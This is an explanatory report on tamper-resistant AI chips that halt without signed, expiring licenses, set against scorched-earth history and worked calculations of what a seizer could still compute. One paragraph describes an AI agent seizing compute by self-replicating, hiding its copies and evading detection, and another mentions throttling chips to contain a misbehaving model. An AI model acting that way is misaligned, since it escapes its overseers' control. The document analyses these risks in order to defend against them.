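# Remote disabling and tamper-resistant AI chips as a way to deny value to whoever seizes them

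## What it means to seize AI chips, and how a chip can refuse to work

Remote disabling is a proposed security measure in which an AI chip would run only while it held a recent, digitally signed permission from someone outside the building. If the chips were taken without the owner's consent, the permissions would stop coming and the chips would halt. Most people who have worked on the idea were thinking of smuggling and export controls, but it also applies to theft, expropriation and war, since whoever captures a data center usually wants its computing power. Engineers call this kind of security function, built into a chip or its basic software, a hardware-enabled mechanism. Phones already have them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of Apple's iPhone, where such a mechanism keeps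 unauthorized software off the device and so helps to deter theft.

The chips in question are AI accelerators, which the textbook chapter *AI Acceleration* defines as specialized hardware that speeds up matrix multiplication (multiplying large grids of numbers together) and the data movement that goes with it. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications, and an accelerator performs thousands of the individual steps at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best-known kind. Analysts use one of them, the H100, as a unit of computing capacity, so an "H100-equivalent" is the capacity of one H100.

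A single AI chip is of little use for building a leading AI model, because developers split the training across many chips that must continually exchange results over very fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical number for a frontier developer above 100,000 H100s. Fleets have since grown well past that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's records of individual data centers, the largest single site held about 760,000 in late May 2026, and the size of the largest site doubles roughly every seven months. What a seizer can do therefore depends heavily on how many chips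 it takes and whether it also gets the network that connects them. A few hundred GPUs can run an existing model but can't train a new frontier model in any useful time.

### Possession, control and use

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so the owner still has them after a theft. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware as a physical and excludable resource, meaning that one party can have it while another goes without. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that computing capacity is easy to count, and easy to detect because large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power. These properties make chips a natural thing to fight over, but they also make the question of who "has" them seem simpler than it is.

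Different parties can have possession, control and use of the same AI chips. Possession is physical custody of the chips. Control is the power to decide what runs on them and to stop it. Use is getting computation out of them. This division is common in the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rent it from cloud providers. Colossus 1, for a time the largest AI data center in the world, belongs to SpaceXAI, and Anthropic uses it. A cloud provider keeps the chips on its own premises and sells computing power on demand, which gives it new leverage over the customer at every renewal, as CNAS (2025) observes.

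*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that an AI supercomputer's location does not settle who uses it, since customers reach many of these systems remotely. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that U.S. companies operate 18% of 775 data center projects outside the United States, but 48% by investment value. This estimate is rough because the study could not identify any operator for more than a third of the total value. Both the country where a site stands and the country where its operator has its headquarters may claim legal authority over it, but control depends on enforcement power, international agreements and whether the company cooperates. Some Gulf states have proposed "digital embassies", described in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, under which foreign firms and governments would keep their data and systems under their own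 law wherever the hardware stood. Like a locked chip, a digital embassy is meant to separate possession from control, but it relies on legal agreement rather than engineering.

Seizing chips means gaining control of them without the consent of their rightful holder, whether by force, expropriation, theft, smuggling or unauthorized access through software. Denying value means arranging beforehand for the chips to be of little use to whoever seizes them.

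### Five kinds of seizer

Technical papers tend to sort attackers by their resources. Ansari separates commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs mainly against a clandestine non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion, and treats a nation-state that openly tries to unlock chips as the harder case. Sorting by resources makes sense for judging whether someone can break a lock, but the value of a seizure depends more on what the seizer ends up holding, whether anyone knows about the seizure, and how long it lasts.

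Thieves and smugglers take loose hardware to a place of their choosing and rely on secrecy. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner over more than $300 million worth of servers. Smugglers have often paid for the goods but lack the consent of the seller or of the government that licensed the sale. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that standalone GPUs such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. A smuggler who isn't caught keeps the chips for their whole useful life, which is fairly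 short, since CNAS estimates that customers replace them every three to four years.

A host government that expropriates a foreign-owned site gets the building, the power supply, the cooling, the network that connects the chips, and possibly the staff, as well as the chips themselves. The owner notices at once, but the government can keep the site indefinitely because it is on its own territory. Short of expropriation, Brookings warns that host states may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter operations, and may gain leverage over the United States because moving a data center is expensive. At Stargate UAE, a campus in the Emirates, Epoch AI's records list the owner as G42, the Emirati state-backed AI company, and the user as OpenAI, so a hostile act there would consist of cutting off OpenAI, with no change of ownership. Nothing suggests that the Emirati government plans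 this, but the safeguards have weakened. In July 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on chip exports to the country, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that this also removed the security conditions on earlier shipments.

An invading army also acts openly and may take a complete site, but it has to fight its way there. The nearest recent case involved damage but no capture. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes caused structural damage, interrupted power and led to further water damage from the fire suppression systems. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the Emirates were still offline in July, according to Just Security. An army could easily capture intact chips but have no electricity to run them. It keeps the chips only as long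 as it holds the ground, unless it trucks the portable ones away, in which case its position resembles the smuggler's.

The insider is someone the rightful holder trusts, who works for the chipmaker, the server builder or the data center. Some insiders divert hardware. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the alleged illegal sale of AI servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers. Other insiders don't need to move the chips, because an administrator with the right credentials can run unauthorized work on them in their racks. This kind of insider has access and knowledge rather than physical possession of the hardware. Both kinds of seizure stay hidden, and the second ends as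 soon as someone notices and revokes the credentials.

The last seizer is an AI system that takes over computers through software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including its model weights (the numbers that training produced), on other machines without human supervision. It also raises the possibility that an agent would evade detection, hide its copies and persist across computing clusters. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that people release deliberately from agents that spread on their own initiative, and holds that the latter face additional barriers. In both cases the seizer can use the chips and has some control over them, but never physically possesses them. The chips stay where they were, the owner can still cut the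 power, and the site may appear from outside to be operating normally. The seizure lasts until the owner finds it and succeeds in shutting it down.

### How a chip checks for permission

Petrie explains that there is no reliable way to send a shutdown signal to a stolen chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded, and without an internet connection. Designers therefore use a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission. This permission is a license, a signed message that lets a particular chip run for a limited time or amount of work. The authorizer is whoever holds the secret key that signs licenses.

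The chip must be able to tell a real license from a forged one. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with a pair of keys. The authorizer signs each license with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a public key. A thief who extracts the public key cannot forge a license with it, because it can only check signatures. If the chip and the authorizer shared a password instead, a thief who read it out of one chip could use it to forge licenses.

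An example with small numbers from RSA, an older scheme, shows the principle. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7.

- The chip picks a random number, say 4, and sends it to the authorizer.
- The authorizer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the digital signature.
- The chip raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. That matches the number it sent, so it accepts the license.

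Anyone who knows 3 and 33 can do the check. Signing requires the 7, and finding it means splitting 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy for 33, but real systems use numbers of about 600 digits, which no publicly known method can split on existing computers in a practical amount of time. Petrie's design uses arithmetic based on elliptic curves instead, but the two keys have the same roles.

The random 4 is a nonce, a number meant to be used once. Without it, a thief could record the signature 16 and reuse it forever. If the chip picks 5 next time, the old signature still works out to 4, so the chip rejects it (the correct signature would be 14). With so few numbers to choose from, the chip would soon repeat a nonce. Petrie proposes nonces 128 binary digits long, and calculates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

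None of this helps if the thief can replace the program that does the checking. In the simpler designs, that program is part of the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. The usual protection is secure boot, which lets the device start only if its firmware carries the chipmaker's signature. But a thief could still reinstall older signed firmware. If version 7 introduces the license check, for example, version 6 still has a genuine signature but no check. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. Once the minimum is 7, version 6 will not load. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already has both features, but notes that a flaw in any signed version at or above the minimum can still be exploited.

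### The argument in five premises

Petrie writes that stolen or smuggled chips "would be rendered useless without a valid license." That clause omits several steps in the argument for expecting fewer seizures. The full argument is as follows.

1. **The attacker wants to use the chips.** The aim is computing power, and not merely to deprive the owner of it.
2. **Taken chips stop working.** Existing permissions run out, the new holder cannot get more, and this happens early enough in the three or four years of a chip's useful life to matter.
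3. **The lock cannot be removed cheaply across many chips.** Opening one chip in a laboratory is no great loss to the defender. Petrie sets the goal as preventing unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more.
4. **What remains is worth little.** This covers the locked chips themselves and everything that came with them, such as memory, spare parts, power equipment and the building.
5. **The attacker knows and believes all this beforehand.** An attacker who discovers the lock afterwards has still carried out the seizure.

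The conclusion is that seizure pays less than it would if the chips had no lock.

Let V be the value to the attacker of the whole haul with working chips, R its value with locked chips, U the cost of unlocking them (including delay), and K the cost of the seizure. Without a lock, the attacker gains V − K. With one, the attacker can either unlock the chips or use the haul as it is, and so gains the larger of V − U and R, minus K. The lock therefore reduces the gain by U or V − R, whichever is smaller. This means the third and fourth premises have to hold together: the lock achieves little if unlocking is cheap, even when the locked equipment is worthless, or if the locked equipment is nearly as valuable as working equipment, even when the lock is very hard to break. Under the fifth premise, the relevant values of U and R are the attacker's own estimates before the attack. K doesn't affect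 the reduction, because the lock doesn't make the chips any harder to take.

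## Scorched earth and deterrence by denial

Retreating armies have long destroyed assets to keep the enemy from using them. There is no reported case of an army capturing a large AI data center in working order, so these demolitions are some of the best evidence on whether defenders can make an asset useless before an attacker can use it, and whether that prospect deters attackers.

Deterrence means discouraging an action by making it seem not worth taking. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds. Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that the attack will probably fail, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that it will suffer for attacking even if it succeeds. Snyder was writing about the Cold War, when denial mostly meant having enough troops to hold territory and punishment mostly meant nuclear retaliation.

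The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a simple model in which deterrence works when

costs × P(costs) > benefits × P(benefits)

P(costs) is the probability that the defender carries out its threat, and P(benefits) is the probability that the attack succeeds. Punishment raises the attacker's expected costs. Denial in Snyder's sense lowers P(benefits), while scorched earth lowers the benefits themselves, so the attacker gains less even if the attack succeeds.

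Scorched earth is a defender's destruction of things that an enemy is about to capture and could use. It is an act rather than a threat, so an army that burns its fuel depots without warning denies the enemy fuel without deterring anyone. Even with a warning, scorched earth differs from Snyder's deterrence by denial, which depends on stopping the capture.

Destroying an asset can punish an invader as well as deny it a gain. Suppose a country gets 10 a year from trading with a factory across the border and would get 30 a year from owning it. If the country invades and the defender destroys the factory, the invader gets nothing. It is denied the extra 20 and punished by losing the 10 it had before. A government that expropriated a foreign-owned data center could suffer both if the chips stopped working, because it would also lose the rent and taxes that the site used to bring in. A smuggler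 who never had access to the chips would only miss the gain.

### The refineries at Palembang

Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, largely to capture oil. It needed at least 7.9 million tons a year for its war, as de Vries recounts in *The Battle for Oil in the Dutch East Indies*, and the island of Sumatra could supply 5.3 million. Two refineries stood on opposite banks of a river near the Sumatran city of Palembang. Pladjoe, owned by the Royal Dutch Shell subsidiary BPM, processed half of the colony's oil. Soengei Gerong belonged to an American competitor.

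Japanese troops had orders to take the oil centers quickly and undamaged, and Dutch troops had orders to destroy them first. The colonial authorities had boasted that they would pour 10,000 tons of oil a day into the river and burn any convoy that came up it. In January 1942 the Dutch wrecked the wells on the island of Tarakan, where the defenders held out until the destruction was complete, according to the press report *A Grave Loss*. The Japanese responded by trying to arrive before the demolition crews could finish. In mid-February they surprised the defenders by dropping almost 600 paratroopers near Palembang.

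The Dutch commander had wanted to wait as long as possible before destroying the refineries. The oil companies had also influenced the plan for Pladjoe, which would leave the main installation intact. Headquarters ordered the demolition in the middle of the night, with the attack already under way. In the rush, the soldiers damaged neither the refinery nor its huge storage tanks. The Japanese put out a fire in the boilers, closed valves and disarmed most of the charges. Across the river at Soengei Gerong, Dutch troops held the attackers off long enough to set a time-delayed charge, and destroyed 80% of the refinery there, including the tanks.

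A February 16 newspaper report from London, *Biggest in History*, called the demolition of the Palembang oil fields the greatest deliberate destruction the world had seen. According to de Vries, Japanese engineers and drilling crews repaired the damage easily and resumed production after six months. Some work at the colony's oil sites restarted within weeks, though output in 1942 fell to less than half its 1938 level. The repairs required scarce workers. Japan sent 4,000 oil technicians to the Indies, and for almost a year it forced about 150 of the oil companies' employees to work at Palembang. After Japan moved these employees to prison camps, the remaining staff struggled to maintain the modern machinery and production dropped.

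The occupation lasted about three and a half years, so Japan lost roughly a seventh of its time with the refineries to the demolition. Cutting off oil shipments did more damage than the demolition did. In August 1943, tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels a month to Japan from its southern conquests, according to Financial History (2020). American submarines then began to concentrate on the shipping lanes, and by October 1944 shipments had fallen to 300,000 barrels a month.

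Demolition doesn't need to cause a long delay if the captor doesn't stay long. German troops held the Soviet oil field at Maikop from August 1942 to January 1943. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, most of the field's wells and facilities were already wrecked when they arrived. A six-month delay there would have covered the whole occupation. For AI chips that last three or four years, six months is between an eighth and a sixth of their useful life, and arguably the most valuable part, since chips are worth most when new.

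### "Broken Nest"

The best-known modern proposal for scorched earth concerns chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) judge that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. If so, denial in Snyder's sense is no longer credible. They recommend that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades, as part of a package that also includes guerrilla resistance, sanctions and military buildups by China's neighbors.

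McKinney and Harris call this a punishment strategy. Chinese suppliers made only 6% of the semiconductors that China used in 2020, so losing TSMC would idle the country's high-tech industries in the middle of a war, and the economic costs would last for years. To make the threat believable, they suggest a mechanism that triggers automatically once an invasion is confirmed. Their precedent is Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to help deter Nazi Germany.

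Critics doubted that chips would weigh much in China's decision. Eric Chan, a strategist with the US Air Force, debated McKinney and Harris in a podcast also called *Broken Nest* (McKinney, Harris and Chan, 2022). Chan argued that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had shown he was willing to accept heavy economic losses for ideological goals, and that cutting off food and fuel would matter more. Harris replied that they had argued that China had come to depend on Taiwanese chips and so had something to lose, not that it wanted Taiwan for its chip industry. Cliff (2022), in the second part of *Broken Nest*, agreed partly with each side. In a war, China could lose its exports to the United States and Japan, worth more than $600 billion a year, and losing some chip plants would be relatively minor by comparison. Cliff still thought that anything that added to China's losses from an invasion would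 help to deter it.

This objection is weaker for AI data centers when whoever seizes them is a thief, a smuggler or a government that wants computing power, but it applies fully when an army invades for other reasons and a data center happens to be in its path. Locking the chips won't stop that invasion, though it may still keep the invader from using them.

Other objections concerned the harm to everyone else. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, estimated the damage to the world economy at two trillion dollars within a year. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* pointed out that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles. The idea also did political harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* described how Chinese officials and state media had recast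 it as an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan."

In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) replied that an invasion would devastate the economy anyway, and that a deterrent works better when the outcome is more certain. McKinney also gave more weight to denial than the original article did. Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, had called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC, so at least some influential people in China saw the plants as a prize.

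The balance between denial and punishment in the threat can change over time. American export controls push China to buy fewer Taiwanese chips and make more of its own. McKinney observes that this reduces what China would lose in a war, and so weakens the punishment. If China's efforts to make its own chips fail, the plants become more tempting to capture and denying them matters more. The Stimson Center reports that Trump administration officials have demanded that 40% of chip manufacturing move to the United States by 2028. A shift that large would make the destruction of Taiwan's plants easier for Americans to contemplate, even though it would hurt the Taiwanese just as much.

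Threatening to destroy something that third parties need can also backfire. In April 1940 a senior Romanian official told Germany that Romania would destroy its oil fields if either the Soviet Union or Germany attacked. When the Soviet Union demanded Romanian territory in June, Germany, which depended on the oil, pressed Romania to give up the land without a fight. Romania did so and kept its oil fields. Countries that rely on Taiwanese chips might be tempted to press Taiwan in the same way.

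### The reported switch in TSMC's machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML could disable the most important machines in TSMC's plants without explosives. Only ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest features on chips. Each is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million.

The story about a switch relied entirely on anonymous sources. In the version the Bangkok Post carried, two people said that American officials had privately raised concerns about what would happen in an invasion. Two others said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. The sources described the shut-off as part of the regular servicing and updates the machines need.

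Far less is on the record. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three parts of the US government did not respond. ASML also gave no comment for TNW's *Chip wars* (2024), which called it uncertain whether the company had this power. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that a military invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable," but did not mention a switch. McKinney reads remarks by Taiwan's technology minister that May as implying that a shut-off command could be sent over the internet, but that interpretation falls well short of confirmation.

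Even if no switch exists, China might be unable to run captured machines for long. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar argument about the rest of the plant, which relies on equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Washington could forbid these companies to support the equipment, and China would then be unable to maintain it. This dependence is in effect a dead man's switch that uses spare parts and service visits instead of signed licenses.

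It is a loose one, because nobody sets its expiry date. A captor could keep machines running with stored parts or parts stripped from other machines. TSMC's staff already do some routine maintenance under joint service contracts, so a captor who kept the staff would keep part of that skill. McKinney worries mainly about the longer run. Chinese engineers surprised many people with what they achieved on an older generation of lithography machines, and given time they would probably get captured EUV machines to work well enough. McKinney adds that telling China the plants would be useless anyway, while promising to leave them standing, is almost an invitation to take them.

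AI accelerators lack even this natural protection. Once installed, they can run for years without the chipmaker's help, given electricity, cooling and the occasional replacement. A license requirement would deliberately create the kind of dependence that EUV machines have because they are so hard to maintain.

### What denial needs in order to work

In the first section's terms, a lock reduces the attacker's gain by U (the cost of unlocking) or V − R (the value lost if the chips stay locked), whichever is smaller. That assumed the attacker was sure the chips would stop. Suppose the attacker instead puts the probability at p. The attacker then expects to get the haul in working order with probability 1 − p and to run into the lock with probability p, so the expected gain falls by

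p × (the smaller of U and V − R)

The same expression covers explosives if U stands for the cost of repair. The history above suggests that the probability p depends on whether the defender is willing to act and can finish in time, that R, the value of whatever survives, depends on how complete the destruction is, and that U depends on how hard the damage is to repair. These factors deter only an attacker who knows about them in advance.

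The most destructive method isn't always the best deterrent. Suppose, for illustration, that seizing assets worth 100 would cost the attacker 70, for a gain of 30. Explosives would destroy 90 of the value, but the attacker thinks there is only a 30% chance that the defender will set them off in time. The expected loss is 27, which still leaves the attacker a gain of 3. An electronic lock would cost only 40 to break, but the attacker is 90% sure it will work. The expected loss is then 36, which is more than the gain of 30, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

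Explosives are fastest once someone sets them off, but somebody first has to place them, receive an order and survive long enough to carry it out, which went wrong at Pladjoe. An expiring license needs no action during the attack, but the captor can use the chips until it runs out. A remote shut-off command acts at once if it gets through. McKinney warns that it may not, since only fifteen fiber-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet and China could cut them before invading. Cutting the cables would block a shut-off command, but if the chips relied on licenses sent over the network, it would stop them from getting new ones.

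A lock can also cover every chip in a building evenly, which demolition crews working in the dark can't guarantee. But it leaves the chips, power equipment and everything else physically intact, and thieves have found uses for locked phones. Explosives can do better without leveling the site if they destroy the part that is hardest to replace. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, a 1942 American air plan, applied this reasoning to Japan, which could get plenty of crude oil from the Indies but had little spare refining capacity, so the refineries were the better target. In an AI data center, the accelerators are usually the hardest part for a captor under export controls to replace.

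The most likely weakness of a locked chip is that whoever seizes it may find a way to unlock it. No engineer can restore a shattered chip. A wrecked refinery is repairable, but each one needs its own engineers and materials. A flaw in one chip's lock, however, may exist in every chip of the same design, so a laboratory might take years to open the first chip and only minutes to open each of the next ten thousand.

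A threat to lock chips is far more credible than a threat to destroy an industrial site. The Dutch held back at Pladjoe because the refinery was worth so much to its owners, and an attacker can predict that kind of hesitation. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, conclude that a Taiwanese threat to destroy the plants would have limited credibility. An automatic trigger would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm would then destroy the country's most valuable industry. McKinney now prefers what he calls a "soft kill," partly because it avoids accidental triggering, and thinks that involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more believable. A false alarm with a lock would only idle the chips, and a day's stoppage is less than a tenth of one percent of a chip's useful life. Expiring licenses also spare the authorizer the decision a refinery's owner faces,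 because a captor's chips stop working unless the authorizer renews them.

A lock also makes it easier to warn attackers in advance, because the owner can let the licenses lapse on a few chips in front of witnesses and renew them the next day. But an attacker who knows about the threat may still go ahead. Japan knew what the Dutch intended and sent paratroopers to get there first. Someone planning to seize locked chips might try to stockpile licenses beforehand or prepare to pressure the authorizer.

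Remote disabling is reversible, which makes it easier for the chips' owner to threaten but also means the owner may later bargain the threat away. A captor would hold chips it couldn't run, while the authorizer could sign licenses for chips it no longer held, so each would have something the other wanted. BPM was in a similar position after the war, and in September 1946 it got its Pladjoe refinery back through a deal with the new Indonesian Republic, de Vries writes, with no involvement from the Dutch government or army. The company agreed to pay the Republic out of its profits and to hire the Indonesian workers who were occupying the site. A company that had lost a data center might likewise sell the captor licenses for a share of the revenue rather than get nothing. The defender can also use reversibility by offering to restore the licenses if the captor gives the site back, an offer it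 couldn't make about a refinery that had burned down.

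## Licenses that expire: how a chip can be disabled from a distance

Bargaining and deterrence can work only if captured chips stop running, as the second premise requires, and do so early enough in their useful life to matter.

An "off" command may never reach a captured chip, because it has to travel over a network that the captor controls. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose circuits that would slow a chip down when a trusted authority sends a signal, and they acknowledge that an adversary may try to block it. They focus mainly on an AI model misbehaving on chips that its operators still hold. In that case, staff could cut the power if the signal failed, but they could not do so after someone else had seized the building.

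A captor who blocks communications to a chip with a dead man's switch also blocks the new licenses it needs to keep running. The chip doesn't need a live connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that hardware can check a license locally and that someone can deliver the next one by hand, a scheme engineers call offline licensing.

### Licensing through a firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that a chipmaker could add to existing chips by updating their firmware. Each license is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the ID of the chip it is for, its own ID, and the number of clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits.

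1. Secure boot confirms that the chipmaker signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused license.
3. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license's own ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
4. If the license passes, the firmware records its ID as used and adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
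5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to step 2.

If the firmware finds no valid license, it sends an error message and the chip does no computation until one arrives.

The chip's ID prevents a captor from using one license on thousands of chips, and the rising license IDs prevent anyone from using the same license twice. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so replacing it would invalidate the chipmaker's signature, and the chip would no longer start.

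Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, would use it up in

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Petrie chose to count cycles because every AI chip can do so and the count closely tracks the time a chip spends running. A chip may also have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. But a license measured in cycles runs out only through use, so an unused one that a captor finds in storage a year later still works, provided the chip hasn't already used a license with a higher ID. A calendar date would fix this, but the chip would then need a clock that its holder couldn't set back.

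Existing chips may also lack the memory for frequent licenses. The record of used licenses has to survive a loss of power, and the captor must not be able to reset it. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow once and never restore, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept a license about every two weeks for four years. Daily licenses would use them up in a little over three months. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number and send it to the regulator to sign, which is the nonce method described in the first section. This needs no record of past licenses, but it requires an exchange of messages for each new license.

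### Thousands of switches inside the chip

In the firmware design, an attacker who defeats one component may unlock the whole chip. Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, instead spreads the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which the chipmaker would build among the circuits that do the computing.

Each block generates its own nonce. The chip collects the nonces and sends them, probably through its owner, to the authorizer, who signs a license for each. When a block receives a valid license, it adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

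Each block also does a small job that the chip depends on. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left if the address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Other blocks could add numbers. When a block stops working, the chip's results become useless. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks while preserving the work they do.

The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator is tiny by comparison, and one published design uses about 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, that gives

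10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This share of the transistors is a reasonable estimate of the share of the chip's area. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could also complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could disable legitimate users' chips.

Petrie would mix in other kinds of block in case someone breaks the main cryptography. One kind uses no cryptography. The chipmaker stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy, and each license must contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. Since every license reveals part of the secret, Petrie would issue these monthly instead of daily. The chip needs all of its blocks to run, so normally the daily ones would stop it first. If a captor learned to forge daily licenses, the monthly blocks would still stop the chip within about a month.

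### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues proposed a milder form of offline licensing in which, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose license expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. O'Gara and colleagues, who draw on the same report, call this a "throttling action" and note that it could limit everything the chip does or just one function, such as memory transfers. The owner could still run diagnostics on a slowed chip and retrieve its data, so a missed renewal would hurt an honest owner less.

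It would also leave a captor with more computing power than the 1% suggests. A hundred thousand chips at 1% do the work of 1,000. Over three and a half years, roughly the useful life of an AI chip, that comes to about 31 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running at full speed for an hour). The computing would be expensive because chips draw a lot of power even when they do little, but a captor with cheap electricity and no other source of chips might accept the expense.

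Ma and colleagues propose circuits that would slow chips far less. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data center GPU, and reduced parts of its memory system to as little as an eighth of normal. Shrinking the main on-chip cache, which holds frequently used data, slowed the chip's processing of a language model's prompt by up to 80% but barely slowed its generation of the answer. Delaying the cache's responses mainly slowed generation instead. Some combinations of cuts slowed the chip more than either cut alone. An 80% cut might buy enough time to investigate a suspicious AI system, but someone who had captured 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 20,000.

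### What a seizer gets before the licenses run out

Suppose someone seizes 100,000 chips at a random moment, and each chip gets a new license only when the old one runs out. On average, half of each license remains. Daily licenses would leave 12 hours per chip, or 1.2 million chip-hours. Licenses lasting 30 days would leave 15 days per chip, or 36 million chip-hours. If the seizure came just after all the licenses were renewed, these amounts would double.

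The 36 million chip-hours that 30-day licenses leave are only about 1.2% of what the chips could do in three and a half years, and the 1.2 million that daily licenses leave are 0.04%. The difference is more serious in absolute terms. If each chip is an H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second during training, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, daily licenses leave enough for about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and 30-day licenses enough for about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Ansari notes, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The captor could perform about a sixth of that number with daily licenses and about five times that number with 30-day licenses. It wouldn't have to finish training before the licenses expired, since it could save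 a half-trained model and continue on other chips.

The authorizer can make the time left on seized chips' licenses less useful by staggering the renewals. If all the licenses run out at midnight, the captor has a complete cluster until midnight. If they run out at different times, the captor gets the same total number of chip-hours on average, but the cluster starts losing chips immediately, and a large training run has to keep adjusting to fewer and fewer chips.

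Stockpiled licenses give a captor many more chip-hours. To limit stockpiling, Petrie's firmware design requires chips to provide signed evidence that they have used their old licenses before the regulator issues new ones. But honest owners need a few spares, partly because a chip that loses power in this design also loses whatever was left on its current license. A captor whose power failed would lose it too. The table shows the average number of chip-hours left to someone who seizes 100,000 chips with the firmware design.

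| License length | No spare licenses | Two spares per chip | Two spares per chip, after a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.2 million | 6 million | 4.8 million |
| 7 days | 8.4 million | 42 million | 33.6 million |
| 30 days | 36 million | 180 million | 144 million |

With two spares per chip, a power cut removes only a fifth of the total licensed time, because the spare licenses are files in permanent memory and still work afterwards. In the embedded design, a power cut would remove all of it, because each block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on and the block issues a new nonce that no old license matches. An insider might persuade the authorizer to fill up the allowances before a planned theft, but unplugging the chips would erase the extra time.

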